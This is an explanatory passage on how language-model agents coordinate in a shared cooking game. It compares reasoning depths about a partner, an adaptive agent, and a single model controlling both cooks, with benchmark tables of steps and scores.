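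If both cooks want the square in front of the pot, two cooks of depth 0 both step forward and block each other. Two cooks of depth 1 each expect the other to step forward, so both hold back. A cook of depth 2 expects its partner to hold back, so it steps forward, but if the partner has depth 0, they block each other. The pair does well when their depths differ by exactly one, because one cook then predicts the other correctly.

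The researchers tested this in a symmetrical kitchen based on Cramped Room. Llama 3.3 controlled each cook, and each pairing had 30 runs. The table gives the average number of steps to finish, with failures counted as 100. A pair that finishes in 44 steps can have made only one soup, because the only pot takes 20 steps to cook each soup.

| First cook | Partner of depth 0 | Partner of depth 1 | Partner of depth 2 |
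|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 100 | 44 | 95 |
| Depth 1 | 44 | 96 | 49 |
| Depth 2 | 99 | 51 | 84 |

More reasoning about a partner can thus make a team worse. A depth-1 cook that does well with a depth-0 partner nearly always fails with a copy of itself. This may explain part of the result from Yuan and colleagues, whose theory-of-mind agents were copies that reasoned to the same depth. Their experiment is weaker evidence on whether prediction helps with a partner that reasons differently.

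Mu and colleagues then built an agent that adapts. It models a partner of each depth, tracks which model has best predicted the real partner's moves, and responds to that model's next predicted move. With partners of fixed depth, it finished in 44 to 58 steps on average. Across a range of partners that included a planner and an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the better version of the adaptive agent averaged 48 steps, compared with 56 to 65 for agents of fixed depth. The agent trained by reinforcement learning averaged 49 in the same test, so the adaptive agent's advantage over ordinary training was tiny.

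The kitchen also exaggerates the problem. The researchers made it symmetrical and set the models to behave almost predictably, so a pair that clashes once tends to clash again. In a simpler game that rewards players for making different choices, two agents of depth 0 earned nothing when they had two options. They averaged 40.5 points out of 75 when the researchers added a third option and made the models' choices more random. Mismatched depths are therefore most harmful when few responses are right and the agents' choices vary too little to break a deadlock.

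### One model for both cooks

In DuoCook, a single vision-language model controls both cooks, so neither cook has to work out an independent partner's intentions. The model makes a separate decision for each cook whenever that cook finishes a job or gets stuck. For each decision, it receives an overhead picture of the kitchen and text that includes the other cook's current job, its destination and the stations it has claimed. The model outputs a job and a square, and the game engine moves the cook there.

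This removes most conflicts between the cooks' conventions. One cook usually chooses a job while the other is already busy with a known one, so the two rarely have to choose at the same time, which is when identical models fail. The remaining failures are mainly in reading the picture, ordering the steps of a recipe and sharing out the equipment.

Jiao and colleagues tested five models on 20 maps, for one episode each. An order earns 20 points plus a tip of up to 8, and consecutive successful deliveries increase the tip. Under these rules, a perfect episode of four orders would earn 136 points. The researchers also ran a script that was given the exact location of every station and the jobs that were possible.

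| Controller | Average score | Orders completed | Maps with a correct delivery | Valid commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.1 | 35.0% | 18 of 20 | 84.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.6 | 28.8% | 16 of 20 | 75.6% |
| Script | 20.2 | 21.3% | 14 of 20 | |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.8 | 12.5% | 8 of 20 | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.2 | 8.8% | 5 of 20 | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.8 | 7.5% | 6 of 20 | 49.7% |

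No model completed all four orders on any map, and 47 of the 100 episodes ended without a correct delivery. All the models ran at a low reasoning effort, so the scores probably understate what they can do. Claude Opus 5 gave more valid commands than Qwen3.8-27B but completed fewer orders, which suggests that choosing jobs that could be done was not enough without a good schedule.

On the three maps that separate the cooks, GPT-6 Astra completed seven of twelve orders (58%) and the script completed one (8%). The model evidently passed ingredients between the cooks, but the comparison overstates its advantage because the script gives passing its lowest priority. The task also differs from playing the original Forced Coordination with a stranger, because the same model decides when one cook puts an onion down and when the other picks it up.

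Jiao and colleagues also gave the two cooks a shared notebook for recording what they had seen. Three models scored higher with it and two scored lower, but none of the differences was statistically reliable. In another test, they cut the instructions from about 3,600 words to 440. GPT-6 Astra then completed 21 orders instead of 31, while three of the other models hardly changed. The shorter text left out the descriptions of the stations and the advice on strategy as well as what the other cook was doing, so the drop doesn't show how much the model had relied on knowing about its partner.
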